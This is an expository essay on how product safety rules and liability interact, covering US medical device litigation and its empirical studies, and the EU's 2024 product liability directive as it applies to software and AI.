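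A safety rule written on the assumption that lawsuits will provide the rest of the deterrence is too weak until those lawsuits become possible. Legislators create this problem when they pass a modest safety law first and promise liability later.

### How a short gap can fix a design

In practice, the law may change during the years a maker sells a product, which the analysis so far has left out. Suppose the dangerous maker must choose its design once, accidents are spread evenly over the product's life, and the rule requiring B applies throughout, but liability starts partway through.

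Choosing C instead of B costs the maker 0.25 million and prevents 0.9 million of expected harm over the product's life. If liability applied from the first day, the maker would pay for a third of that harm, so C would save it 0.3 million. If liability covers only part of the product's life, C saves only that part of the 0.3 million, which exceeds 0.25 million only if liability covers more than five sixths of the life. If a product lasts twelve years and liability starts just over two years late, the maker chooses B, and the product keeps that design for all twelve years.

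The figure of five sixths depends on these numbers. If victims recovered half the time, liability would need to cover only five ninths of the product's life. If an accident cost 60 million, it would need to cover only five twelfths. If an accident cost less than 25 million, the maker would stop at B even with no gap. Discounting raises the threshold, because a firm gives less weight to damages it may owe in ten years than to money it has to spend now. A maker choosing a design compares the whole cost of a safer version with only part of the benefit, so a short gap can determine the design of a product that stays in use long after the gap has closed.

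The maker could redesign the product when liability begins, but by then it would have fewer years of damages left to avoid. Changing tools, tests and paperwork for a product already in production also usually costs more than getting the design right at the start. The same difficulty arises with company mergers, which are costly to undo once the regulator can see their effects. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) studied when a regulator facing this problem should promise not to review a merger again.

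European law strengthens the effect, because strict liability never applies to a product sold during the gap. The maker therefore has to consider what share of its sales will come after liability starts. If it expects to sell most of its stock in the first two years, a liability law that starts in the third year gives it little reason to change the design.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models a firm that does not know whether its product is good or bad for society. The firm can pay for tests before launch. After launch, it keeps receiving information at no direct cost and can withdraw the product if the news gets bad enough. But it earns the same profit from a bad product as from a good one, so without regulation it launches at once and never withdraws.

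They compared three ways of changing this. Liability charges the firm for as long as a bad product stays on sale. Withdrawal regulation lets an authority order the product off the market. Authorisation adds approval before launch. Liability and withdrawal orders can lead to withdrawal at the same point but have different effects before launch. Liability takes a larger share of the firm's profit, so the firm has less reason to pay for testing. A firm that faces only a withdrawal order may test for longer if testing is cheap, because launching later also postpones a possible withdrawal.

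Until liability rules arrive, authorities can still take bad products off the market, but firms have no financial reason to withdraw them voluntarily. This matters less in the model because everyone sees the same evidence. But real manufacturers often see complaints and failures before the authorities do, and a firm that faces no liability has less reason to act on them.

### What a rule leaves out

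A rule does not require care above its minimum. The dangerous maker in the example stops at B, and it would still stop there after the gap if meeting the rule shielded makers from liability. Shavell observed that, as a general legal principle, compliance does not protect a firm from liability. This allows a low rule and a lawsuit to work together.

A rule about how to make a product also does little to limit how much of it a firm sells. Suppose a dangerous product brings its maker 1 million euros before the cost of care and benefits nobody else. Under the rule alone, the maker spends 0.2 million on care, keeps 0.8 million and sells the product, although it causes 1.5 million of expected harm. If the maker had to pay for all the harm, even the best design would cost it 1.05 million, so it would not sell the product. If victims recovered damages only one time in three, the maker would still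 make 0.35 million, so weak liability only partly solves the problem.

Fault-based liability does not limit how many units a careful maker sells, because the maker owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* gives the example of cycling, where a standard of care may require people to wear helmets and obey traffic rules but does not cover how often they ride. Strict liability does affect sales volume, but it came late for electrical goods in Europe.

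The regulator also cannot write a rule about a danger it has not heard of. A maker may be in a better position to find it, but looking costs money. Suppose our maker could run a test to learn whether its product is ordinary or dangerous. Under the rule alone, the result is worth nothing to the maker, because it will stop at B either way. Under liability alone, a maker that mistook a dangerous product for an ordinary one would choose A and expect to pay 1 million, when C would have cost it 0.65 million. Avoiding that mistake is worth 0.35 million, which may be enough to pay for the test.

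*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) studies whether fines and bans could take the place of liability. In its model, the authority can act only after launch and can fine a firm only with proof of harm. A firm can search for harm before launch only by taking resources away from development. If the authority would otherwise leave the product on sale, a firm that finds a danger gains nothing and is fined. If the authority would otherwise ban the product, finding the danger might keep it on sale, but the fine would take all the profit. So the fines and bans that produce the best decisions by the authority also leave the firm with no reason to look for harm.

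The authority can make firms investigate, for example through smaller fines or bans without proof of harm, but each method makes its own decisions worse. Strict liability does better in some circumstances. Figueroa and colleagues cite earlier work by Shavell, in which strict liability leads firms to investigate when a fixed sum buys a conclusive answer. They also cite later work in which it performs less well because the answer may not be conclusive. The European development risks defence at least does not reward ignorance, since it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

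### When makers take care anyway

Firms have other reasons to avoid accidents, and some of these are probably strong enough to make up for the missing threat of damages. In the worked example, moving from B to C costs 0.25 million euros and cuts the chance of an accident by three percentage points. The dangerous maker will therefore choose C, even if it expects no lawsuits, when an accident would cost it more than about 8.3 million euros in other ways. Lost customers, a recall and a fall in its share price could easily cost a well-known brand that much, but probably not an unknown seller that can reopen under another name.

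Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly argues that market forces add to the effect of liability when the likely victims are the firm's own customers, because people avoid products they know are dangerous. Market forces do much less to prevent large accidents that hurt outsiders. Trout adds that firms may underrate rare disasters because of overconfidence, competition or the hope of a government bailout, among other reasons. Even when customers are the victims, reputation deters harm only if people know which product caused it. Buyers of Hungary's unsafe chargers could not tell from the packaging that they were dangerous, and a maker will not lose customers over an illness that nobody has traced to its product.

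Fines for breaking the rule do not lead the maker to go beyond B, because a maker at B already complies. A penalty imposed after an accident could, because it would count towards the 8.3 million. The cost of a recall would also count, and even a compliant product can be recalled.

Future liability can also influence a firm. In the example, a maker that is certain liability will start after a tenth of the product's life still chooses C. If it thinks the law has an 80 percent chance of passing, it expects liability to cover only 72 percent of the product's life on average, and it chooses B. European manufacturers had no such certainty in the years between the Commission's 1976 proposal and the national laws that followed. An announced date would have given them a much better reason to prepare.

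More liability does not always lead to more safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to firms that build products on it. Making the supplier liable gives the firms a stronger reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less money to invest. Either effect can be larger. In one case the supplier charges its customers more and nobody's safety spending changes.

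For some products, it may be right to have no liability. Henry and colleagues found that this depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. When those benefits are small, liability usefully discourages firms from continuing doubtful projects. When they are large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, liability can deter firms from developing the product at all, and lenient approval without liability is the better policy. On this view, blocking lawsuits over approved products, as the US Supreme Court did for some medical devices in *Riegel*, makes sense only where those benefits are large. The argument assumes that an authority monitors the product and will withdraw it if the evidence becomes unfavorable, which Henry and colleagues note is difficult even for medicines.

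## What device makers did when liability changed

The models predict that a firm facing a safety rule but no lawsuits will do what the rule requires and no more. American medical devices are a good test of this because the rules and the right to sue changed at different times for different products. In 2008 the US Supreme Court removed much of the right to sue over one group of devices but left their safety rules unchanged. In the late 1990s the FDA stopped reviewing another group before sale, and their makers lost a legal protection that had come with the review. Economists have compared both groups with similar devices whose legal position did not change.

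### Device classes and the compliance shield

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most makers of Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, only have to register and meet general requirements. Class II devices, such as X-ray machines, usually go through a lighter review for substantial equivalence, known as 510(k). New Class III devices, such as implanted defibrillators, normally need full premarket approval, which includes clinical studies.

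Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young device companies that put the average cost of FDA-related work at $24 million for the lighter review and $75 million for the full one.

For twenty years after Congress barred states from setting their own device requirements, nobody was sure whether a jury's award of damages counted as such a requirement. If it did, a maker could defend against an injured patient's lawsuit by showing that the FDA had let the device onto the market. This compliance shield rests on pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides state law. In the early 1990s courts often accepted the defense even for devices that had passed only the lighter review.

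### Lohr and Riegel

Two Supreme Court cases, both against the manufacturer Medtronic, settled most of the question. Lora Lohr had a Medtronic pacemaker that failed. According to the Supreme Court's summary, it was a Class III device, but it had gone on sale after the lighter review because it resembled an older product. She and her husband sued in Florida for negligence and under strict liability. A trial judge dismissed the case, and an appeals court revived the claims about the pacemaker's design but not those about its manufacture and warnings. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr*, decided on 26 June 1996, the justices let the whole case go ahead. The lighter review had only checked whether the pacemaker was like an older one. It had set no safety requirements for that particular device that a jury's verdict could contradict.

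Device companies noticed that the ruling left them a possible defense. The trade newsletter The Gray Sheet reported in *Supreme Court Medtronic v. Lohr Ruling Leaves Possibility of Tort Claim Preemption* (1996) that devices given the lighter review had lost their protection from lawsuits, but that five justices' opinions left room for full approval to block such suits.

A Medtronic catheter with full FDA approval burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. In the resulting case, the US Supreme Court held in February 2008, by eight votes to one, that full approval sets federal requirements for a specific device. State claims therefore fail to the extent that they demand anything more or different. This applies to claims of strict liability and of negligence in design, testing, labelling and manufacture. A patient can still sue a maker that departed from what the FDA approved.

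The usual defence of this shield is that the FDA weighs a device's benefits to all patients against its dangers, while a jury sees one injured person and none of the people the device helped. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, attribute this argument to the health-law scholars Leonard Glantz and George Annas. The argument depends on a thorough FDA review, so it is weaker for a device that only had to resemble an older one.

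| Review before sale | Typical devices | Lawsuits before June 1996 | Lawsuits from June 1996 to February 2008 | Lawsuits since February 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond registration | Class I | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lighter review, 510(k) | Class II, and older types in Class III | Courts often blocked them | Mostly allowed | Mostly allowed, unless the FDA has written special controls for that device type |
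| Full premarket approval | Class III | Courts often blocked them | Unclear | Many blocked |

Special controls are requirements that the FDA writes for one type of device, such as a performance standard or a testing guideline. Courts have tended to treat them as federal requirements that a jury may not second-guess.

### Liability removed, safety rules unchanged

The 2008 *Riegel* ruling resembles the gap between safety rules and liability more closely than any other event in this field. Makers of fully approved devices had the same FDA requirements before and after it, but afterwards they had much less to fear from patients' claims. Some companies probably counted on this protection before 2008, because the ruling upheld an appeals court decision that had already rejected Riegel's claims. Any measured effect would therefore be smaller than if the protection had come all at once.

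Plaintiffs' lawyers tried to get around the ruling, for example by arguing that a device had been badly made rather than badly designed, but they only partly succeeded. Galasso and Luo compared fully approved devices with the 510(k) devices that had the most incident reports, and found that the rate of major litigation over the fully approved devices fell significantly after 2008.

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) compared how full approvals changed after *Riegel* in high-risk product categories, where manufacturers gained most from immunity, and in low-risk categories. Approvals rose in the high-risk categories relative to the low-risk ones, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had been holding some products back.

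More approvals could be good or bad for patients. In the models, a firm that does not pay for injuries sells a dangerous product that it would otherwise have dropped, and some of the extra devices may be products like that. Others may be useful devices that lawsuits had kept off the market. Some of the extra approvals may also be for Class III devices that could have gone on sale after the lighter review because they resembled older ones. Since *Riegel*, their makers have had a reason to pay for the full review voluntarily, because only it brings immunity. In that case, removing liability would have led to more testing. A count of approvals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

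Doctors reacted too. A patient who cannot sue the manufacturer may sue the doctor who chose the device, which gives doctors a reason to use it more cautiously. Gentry and McMichael found changes in treatment patterns consistent with this shift in liability. If that is right, some of the deterrence that *Riegel* took away from device makers moved to doctors, who can decide whether to use a device but cannot redesign it.

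### Devices that lost their review and their shield

Rogers studied the opposite change. In 1996 and 1998 the FDA moved some Class II device types, including ventilator tubing, to Class I so its reviewers could concentrate on more dangerous products. Makers no longer had to go through the lighter review. They also could no longer argue that the FDA had cleared the device, so patients could sue them more easily.

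To estimate the effect, Rogers compared the change in these device types with the change over the same years in types that had not moved. The comparison groups were devices with similar records before the change, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA moved to Class I only in 2019. Using several groups makes the estimate less dependent on any one group being a good match.

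Reported hospitalisations involving the deregulated device types were an estimated 61 to 71 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Deaths appeared to fall by 40 to 70 percent, though that estimate is less certain. The chance that a device type had at least one patent filing that mentioned safety in a given year roughly doubled, from about 5 percent. The FDA's recall data begin only in 2000. For some years afterwards, the deregulated types and the comparison group had similar numbers of recalls, but from about the seventh year after the change, the deregulated types had around half as many.

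Reported hospitalisations for deregulated devices rose after the change, but by much less than the comparison devices would predict. A deregulated device type had 0.14 a year before the change, and Rogers's estimates imply about 0.7 a year afterwards, against a predicted 1.8 to 2.5. Reports rose for both groups largely because manufacturers' own reports entered the FDA's public database in August 1996. To check whether this had distorted the result, Rogers looked separately at reports from everybody else, which had no such jump, and found a relative decline there too.

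In Rogers's model, a device can become safer when its review disappears. A company that loses its liability shield will take more care than the old rule required if, at the old level, another dollar spent on safety would save more than a dollar in expected damages and financing costs. This is most likely when the rule was weak, and an expert panel of the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) review was not enough to assure safety.

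The improvement came mainly from companies with enough money to be worth suing, as we would expect if this explanation is right. Among the largest third of firms, the probability of at least one safety-related invention rose by more than 150 percent. Smaller firms responded less, and their serious incidents fell less. After deregulation, the share of claims against small device makers that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply. The comparison covers only publicly traded companies, so even the "small" ones were bigger than a typical start-up. The smallest firms may have responded even less.

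In 2015 the FDA lifted the review requirement for more than 200 further types of Class II device. Most had no special controls, so patients could already sue their makers. Rogers found no significant change in hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents or deaths, and none in recalls for up to eight years. More new companies entered these markets than after the earlier deregulation, so competition or new inventions alone are unlikely to explain the earlier gains. The result also suggests that the lighter review added little safety for low-risk devices whose makers already faced lawsuits.

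Apart from the quality of the reports, there are two reasons for caution about the earlier result. The first is that the devices lost the review and the liability shield together. Removing the shield while keeping the review would best isolate the shield's effect, and *Lohr* did roughly that for Class II devices in June 1996. But the database began including manufacturers' reports only two months later, which makes it hard to compare injuries before and after the ruling.

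The other concerns the date of *Lohr*. If the ruling ended the shield for 510(k) devices, as The Gray Sheet reported, the types that the FDA moved in 1998 had little protection left to lose. The same was true of the types that stayed in Class II, some of which served as comparisons, and their makers became easier to sue at about the same time. If *Lohr* only weakened the protection, as Rogers describes, deregulation could have removed the rest. The liability explanation therefore depends on how much of the shield lower courts still recognised between 1996 and 1998. The evidence on company size supports it, but not conclusively.

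The FDA also chose to deregulate devices with good records. The 1998 criteria included no reported deaths in previous years and well-understood characteristics. The results do not imply that a pacemaker would become safer without a review.

### From full review to lighter review

Rogers also looked at twelve device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses for daily wear. The move replaced a demanding review with a lighter one. Rogers assumes that these devices kept their liability shield, partly because the FDA usually writes special controls for such moves.

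After liability changed, companies went from submitting about one new device per type each year to about four. Submissions rose by roughly 850 percent among the least experienced companies, compared with 50 percent among the most experienced.

Rogers found no consistent, statistically significant change in safety, but with only twelve device types this is weak reassurance. In all three comparisons, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type, from a baseline of 0.25, although only one of the estimates was clearly distinguishable from chance. Part of the increase could reflect more devices in use, which Rogers could not adjust for because insurance records identified procedures for only three of the twelve types. Relaxing the rules while the liability shield remained may therefore have done some harm, but the data are too limited to tell.

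### What happens while a company is being sued

Companies also change their behaviour once lawsuits arrive. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, focusing on multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of many similar lawsuits from around the country. Almost all federal lawsuits over medical devices go through this procedure. During the period, plaintiffs filed about 215,000 cases against 16 of the companies, but these concerned only 28 of the 2,089 product categories in which the 45 companies operated. Those 28 categories averaged about 900 new cases a year for each company sued.

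Companies not facing such litigation in one of these categories applied to the FDA to sell at least one new device there in about 37 percent of years. During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, that share fell by about 40 percent, to about 22 percent. Other companies selling the same kind of product also applied less often, with a decline about half as large. Applications did not decline in neighboring product categories, and in the litigated ones they returned to their old level from around the second year after the litigation ended.

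The timing suggests that companies were waiting for the lawsuits to finish. Applications dropped quickly, stayed low and recovered only once the case was over, whether it had lasted four years or ten. If the companies had just needed time to invent something safer, applications should have started to recover before the end of the longer cases. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that a plaintiff's lawyer may present a redesigned product as evidence that the old one was defective, so a company has a reason to hold back its improvement until it has settled. States differ on whether courts can admit such evidence. While a company waits, patients may go without a safer device that it could already sell.

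The companies kept working on safety in the meantime. Their patenting did not slow, and a larger share of their patents in the litigated fields dealt with safety problems. Devices they introduced during litigation later had fewer reported injuries and deaths than those they introduced before it, and devices introduced after it had fewer still. Galasso and Luo are cautious about this finding because they had no data on how often doctors used each device, and a product that sells badly after a scandal will also produce fewer reports. The proportion of reports that involved injury or death also fell. Low sales alone would not explain this drop, but doctors may also have stopped using these devices on their sickest patients.

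The slowdown came from lawsuits that had already begun, but the threat of a lawsuit can have the opposite effect. A 2017 study by Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell significantly in American states that reduced doctors' liability, compared with other states. This was probably because doctors had less need for technology that would protect them from claims. An older study by the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that large companies with higher liability insurance premiums tended to spend more on research.

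Liability can also do damage when it falls on the wrong company. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), an earlier paper by Galasso and Luo, found that suppliers' increased liability risk sharply reduced innovation in medical implants, while the suppliers' own polymer research continued as before. The suppliers earned little from implants, so leaving that market was cheaper than defending lawsuits.

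### Incident reports that nobody could see

Safety rules also affect liability by determining what the public can find out. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to the FDA, which normally puts the reports in a searchable database. Plaintiffs' lawyers search it for products worth suing over.

Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA let makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries of incidents instead of individual reports, because it had too few staff to read the thousands that arrived each month. The summaries covered about 5.8 million incidents in 102 product categories and went into a database that was not public. The public database received 8.2 million reports over the same years. Few people in medicine knew about the non-public database until Kaiser Health News revealed it in March 2019. The FDA ended the programme that June.

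Galasso and Luo used this episode to test whether lawsuits depend on public information. Companies with more public reports about a product were more likely to face mass litigation over it. Hidden reports made no difference, even though the FDA had them. But the FDA did not allow companies to include deaths in the hidden summaries, and lawyers would be less interested in minor malfunctions. Galasso and Luo therefore also looked at which companies were likely to have known about the programme, and that analysis supported the same conclusion.

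During a gap between safety rules and liability, the regulator's files may be the best record of what went wrong. Victims who later gain a right to sue can use those files as evidence if the regulator publishes them, but if it keeps them confidential, the gap can continue in practice after the law has changed. According to Galasso and Luo, as of 2018 European regulators were collecting a rapidly rising number of device reports and refusing to publish them.

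### Old products and new ones

Most of the evidence that liability can replace review comes from long-established products. Rogers estimated how the effect of lighter review varied with a device type's age, counted from its first appearance in a clinical study, a patent or an FDA application. The measure of safety was the share of incident reports that were serious, which depends less on sales than a simple count does. The estimated effect on safety changed from harmful to beneficial at an age of about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II, and about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I.

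The exact ages deserve little weight. Rogers fitted a straight line through a small number of device types, controlling for other characteristics, and dated many of the Class II types with the help of a language model. With a different measure of harm, the relationship with age was only marginally significant for the first kind of move and not significant for the second. The direction still makes sense, because engineers know how an old device fails, and a court can compare its maker's precautions with established practice. The maker of a new device may not know which precautions would help, and testing before sale reveals more. Kolstad and colleagues had a similar worry about new technologies, where a firm cannot predict how much care a court will demand.

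Over 80 percent of Class III device types are more than 30 years old, and about a quarter of Class II types are more than 63. Rogers sees many candidates for lighter review among them. But by the same estimates, relying on lawsuits instead of review would probably make a technology that is only a few years old less safe, at least at first.

A new product may still benefit from having both safety rules and liability. But in American law, the liability shield is strongest for devices with full approval, which include many of the newest and riskiest. The FDA also runs a Breakthrough Devices Program to get novel products to patients sooner. Johnson (2026) argues in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?* that some of these devices have already harmed patients, who probably have little chance of compensation because of the shield. Johnson would loosen the shield for breakthrough devices and have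 the FDA supervise them more closely before and after approval.

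## How earlier safety rules decide later lawsuits

The FDA's approval of a medical device can block an American patient's lawsuit. Elsewhere, safety rules seldom have so strong an effect, but they still influence later claims. A judge deciding how safe a product should have been needs a standard, and a requirement published years earlier is easier to apply than the opinions of two hired experts. Breaking the rule can prove part of the victim's case, while following it can give the maker a defence, though usually only a partial one. The rule will often also have required the maker to keep records that a lawyer can later request.

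### Breach as proof

In most American states, a company that breaks a safety statute is negligent as a matter of law, a doctrine called negligence per se. The victim does not have to prove what a sensible manufacturer would have done, but the statute must aim to protect people like the victim from the kind of accident that happened. A charger sold without its importer's address may break a rule, but someone shocked by the charger could not rely on that violation, because the missing address did not cause the shock.

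Under strict liability, breaking a safety rule helps to prove that the product was defective. Under the EU's 2024 product liability directive, a court presumes a defect only if the broken rule guards against the kind of harm the victim suffered. This can save a lot of money, because an expert no longer has to persuade a judge how far apart two wires ought to be, and can measure the distance and compare it with the requirement.

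For many European products, though, specifics like the distance are in a harmonised standard, which makers don't have to follow. The law itself requires only that a charger not endanger people. A victim who shows that the maker departed from the standard has good evidence, but the maker can answer that its own design was just as safe. A victim who relies on the general requirement has to show the charger was dangerous, which is more or less what she would have to prove without the presumption. The presumption helps most where the law itself contains something specific, such as a limit on a toxic substance in toys.

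### Compliance as a defence

American courts normally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence that a product was safe, but a jury can reject that evidence. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, gave as the general rule in its 1998 *Restatement* of product liability law that a product that breaches a safety statute is defective with respect to the risk the statute addresses, but one that complies may still be defective. In 1966 Congress likewise provided that meeting a federal car safety standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability under judge-made law.

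Some states give compliance more weight. In Texas, courts presume that a maker is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal standard on the risk in question. The victim can overturn the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the maker withheld relevant information from the government.

Compliance is occasionally a full defence, as it was for device makers in *Riegel*. Despite the 1966 provision, it also defeated a claim by Alexis Geier, who crashed her 1987 Honda, which had no driver's airbag. The federal standard had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and in 2000 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a jury could not hold a carmaker liable for making that choice. In 2011 the court allowed a similar claim about a lap belt in a Mazda, because preserving the carmaker's choice had not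 been an important aim of the seat belt rule. The outcomes therefore depended on what officials had been trying to achieve when they wrote the rules, without these lawsuits in mind.

The European defence is much narrower, because the maker must prove that obeying the law caused the defect. A rule that sets a minimum almost never causes a defect, since the maker could have exceeded it. So a European maker can pass every required test and still lose, although the court will take its compliance into account.

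### Records as evidence

Safety rules also produce evidence, because makers have to prepare technical documentation before sale, carry out any required tests, and report problems afterwards. Without these rules, companies might not test or keep such records, especially if they expect a lawsuit, because a test that finds a danger can later be used against them.

New rules keep adding to the records that victims could use in lawsuits. Some of the reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). But a report to an authority helps a victim only if she can obtain it, and American patients could not see the incident reports that the FDA kept out of its public database.

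### What the 2024 directive covers

The articles of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) use all three of these routes. The directive also contains recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the law.

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. According to the recitals, this applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the publisher of an e-book containing a wrong drug dose is not liable under the directive, while the developer of a dose calculator that produces the same wrong dose can be. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that writes the wrong dose in a sentence is more like the e-book or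 the calculator.

Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software.

Under Article 6, victims can recover for injury, property damage, lost private files and the financial losses that follow from these, such as lost income. The 1985 directive excluded property damage below 500 ECU. The new one has no such threshold, and it stops member states and contracts from capping what a maker owes. But it does not compensate people who have suffered only a financial loss, an invasion of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. They will be strictly liable for injuries but not for money that the agent loses, and JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear such losses. Many of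 the harms people fear from AI therefore fall outside the directive, and their victims have to rely on other laws, without the help with proof that the abandoned AI Liability Directive would have given them.

### How a court judges a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that EU or national product safety law requires. The court also considers how people can be expected to misuse the product, whether it keeps learning after the sale, and whether an authority has recalled it, though a recall does not by itself create a presumption that the product is defective. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, its failure to do so counts against it. A maker cannot escape liability by printing a long list of warnings.

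Courts traditionally judged a product by the standards of the day it went on sale. The new directive moves that date later for any product the maker still controls, including any it can still update. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) concludes that these makers in effect have to keep up with current safety standards. This weakens one advantage of selling during a gap, because the maker of a connected product cannot rely indefinitely on the standards that applied at launch.

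American device companies held back improved designs during lawsuits. Article 7 also gives makers less reason to do this, because a better product or an update does not by itself make the earlier version defective. A victim can still cite the improvement alongside other evidence.

### A whole group of implants

The case that did the most to make defects easier to prove began with a manufacturer's own safety warning. In 2005 the manufacturer told doctors that a seal in some of its pacemakers could degrade and drain the battery early. It advised them to consider replacing the devices, according to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015). Two German patients had theirs replaced, and their health insurer sued the importer for the cost. The importer later became part of Boston Scientific.

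EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* reports that an expert put the chance of early failure at 17 to 20 times the normal level, but nobody had shown that either patient's own pacemaker was faulty. The importer argued that this lack of proof decided the case in its favour.

The EU's Court of Justice disagreed. It reasoned that people who depend on an implant to stay alive may expect an especially high level of safety, and that a device with an abnormal potential for harm does not provide it. All the devices in the group could therefore count as defective. The importer also had to pay for the replacement operations, because the surgery restored the safety the patients had been entitled to. In a parallel case about defibrillators, the maker had recommended only switching off a magnetic switch, and the court left it to German judges to decide whether that was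 enough.

Sanchez Graells criticised the ruling in *Don't skip a beat* because makers may pass the cost on to patients through higher prices, and because it gives too much weight to the maker's recommendation. If a doctor replaces a device against the maker's advice and a court finds the operation unnecessary, the doctor may be held responsible. Doctors would then have a reason to follow the maker's advice, even though they are the main check on it. The maker also has a reason to recommend the cheaper remedy. To address this, the court let national judges overrule the recommendation, but they would do so years after the doctor had to choose.

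The 2024 directive keeps the principle in its recitals, slightly reworded. A court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one "already proven to be defective". The rule could naturally extend to software, since thousands of users may run identical code. But the recital bases the rule on the very high safety people expect of products such as life-sustaining devices, so it may not help someone with a faulty shopping app.

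### Disclosure and presumptions

Article 9 lets a victim who sues and shows that the claim is plausible obtain relevant evidence from the maker. The court must keep the request proportionate and can protect trade secrets. The maker may have to compile a new document from information it already holds and present it in an understandable form. According to Freshfields, the evidence about an AI product could include source code, training data and test reports. The maker can also request evidence from the victim.

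Under Article 10, courts presume that a product is defective if its maker withholds evidence or breaks safety rules. The recitals give the example of a product that cannot keep a log of its operation when the law requires one. A maker therefore gains nothing by leaving out logs that might have been used against it.

Until a court rules, it is unclear which of the AI Act's duties count as safety requirements for this purpose. Freshfields distinguishes between duties about the product, such as accuracy, cybersecurity and the quality of training data, and duties about the company's processes, such as risk management and documentation. Breaking a product duty bears directly on how safe the product is, but a company with poor paperwork may still have made a safe product, so the firm doubts that breaches of process duties should count. Yet the same article gives a missing risk management system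 as an example of a breach that could trigger the presumption. The European Justice Forum, a Brussels group representing business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on Article 10, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

In technically complex cases, the victim only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely for it to be presumed. This presumption does not depend on any safety rule. In a case about an AI system, she does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes her case difficult. Freshfields calls this a reversal of the burden of proof in practice. That seems too strong, since the aim, according to the recitals, is to avoid such a reversal, and the victim still has to produce enough evidence to make the defect likely.

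### The maker's defences

Article 11 keeps the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, alongside the narrow defence for obeying the law. The test is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not what the maker knew. If the maker can still update the product, the relevant period now lasts until the maker loses control of it, so the defence becomes harder to use as researchers publish more about the technology. Earlier safety rules also weaken the defence, because a maker can hardly argue that a danger was undiscoverable if a rule already required testing for it.

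A maker also escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the cause was software, or a missing safety update, that was within the maker's control. The maker cannot reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who exploited a weakness in the product. It may owe less, or nothing, to a user who carelessly failed to install an update.

Member states that already refuse the defence for undiscoverable defects may continue to do so. Others may refuse it for particular categories of product if they can justify this by a public interest and wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

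### Products sold too early

None of this helps people injured by older products, because the directive applies only to products that makers or importers place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive was to continue only for products from before that day, so neither law would have covered goods that reached the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

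Placing a product on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, to a distributor or to a customer. A charger that an importer sent to a wholesaler in November 2026 therefore falls under the old law even if somebody buys it in February 2027. If it injures the buyer, she will have to prove the defect without the new presumptions, though she can still use the court's rulings on implants and vaccines. Claims under the 1985 directive can arise for ten years after a product first goes on sale, so both laws will be in use until late 2036.

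The difference is greatest for software that a company sold separately before the change, since the developer may not be strictly liable at all under the old law. A large enough update would probably bring that software under the new law, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as newly supplied when it is modified, including when the modification comes from an AI system's continued learning. Routine updates do not qualify. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it goes beyond what the maker's first risk assessment foresaw and creates a new or greater danger.

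The new law also depends on each member state adopting it. By about September 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Baird (2026) listed seven states that had not yet published a draft, among them France, Ireland and Austria. Germany passed its law in October. Austria had published a draft by then, but its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A victim normally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until the state has put it into national law, so some people will have to wait for the new rules, as French consumers did after 1988.

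### A late ambulance

An invented case shows what difference a safety rule makes. A man having a heart attack calls an ambulance service whose software has an AI feature that ranks calls by urgency. The feature misinterprets what he says because of his accent. The ambulance arrives an hour late, and he survives with lasting heart damage. The AI Act treats systems that rank emergency calls as high-risk, so they must meet its requirements on accuracy, training data and logging. In this example, the software is not a medical device, and no other specific safety rules apply to it.

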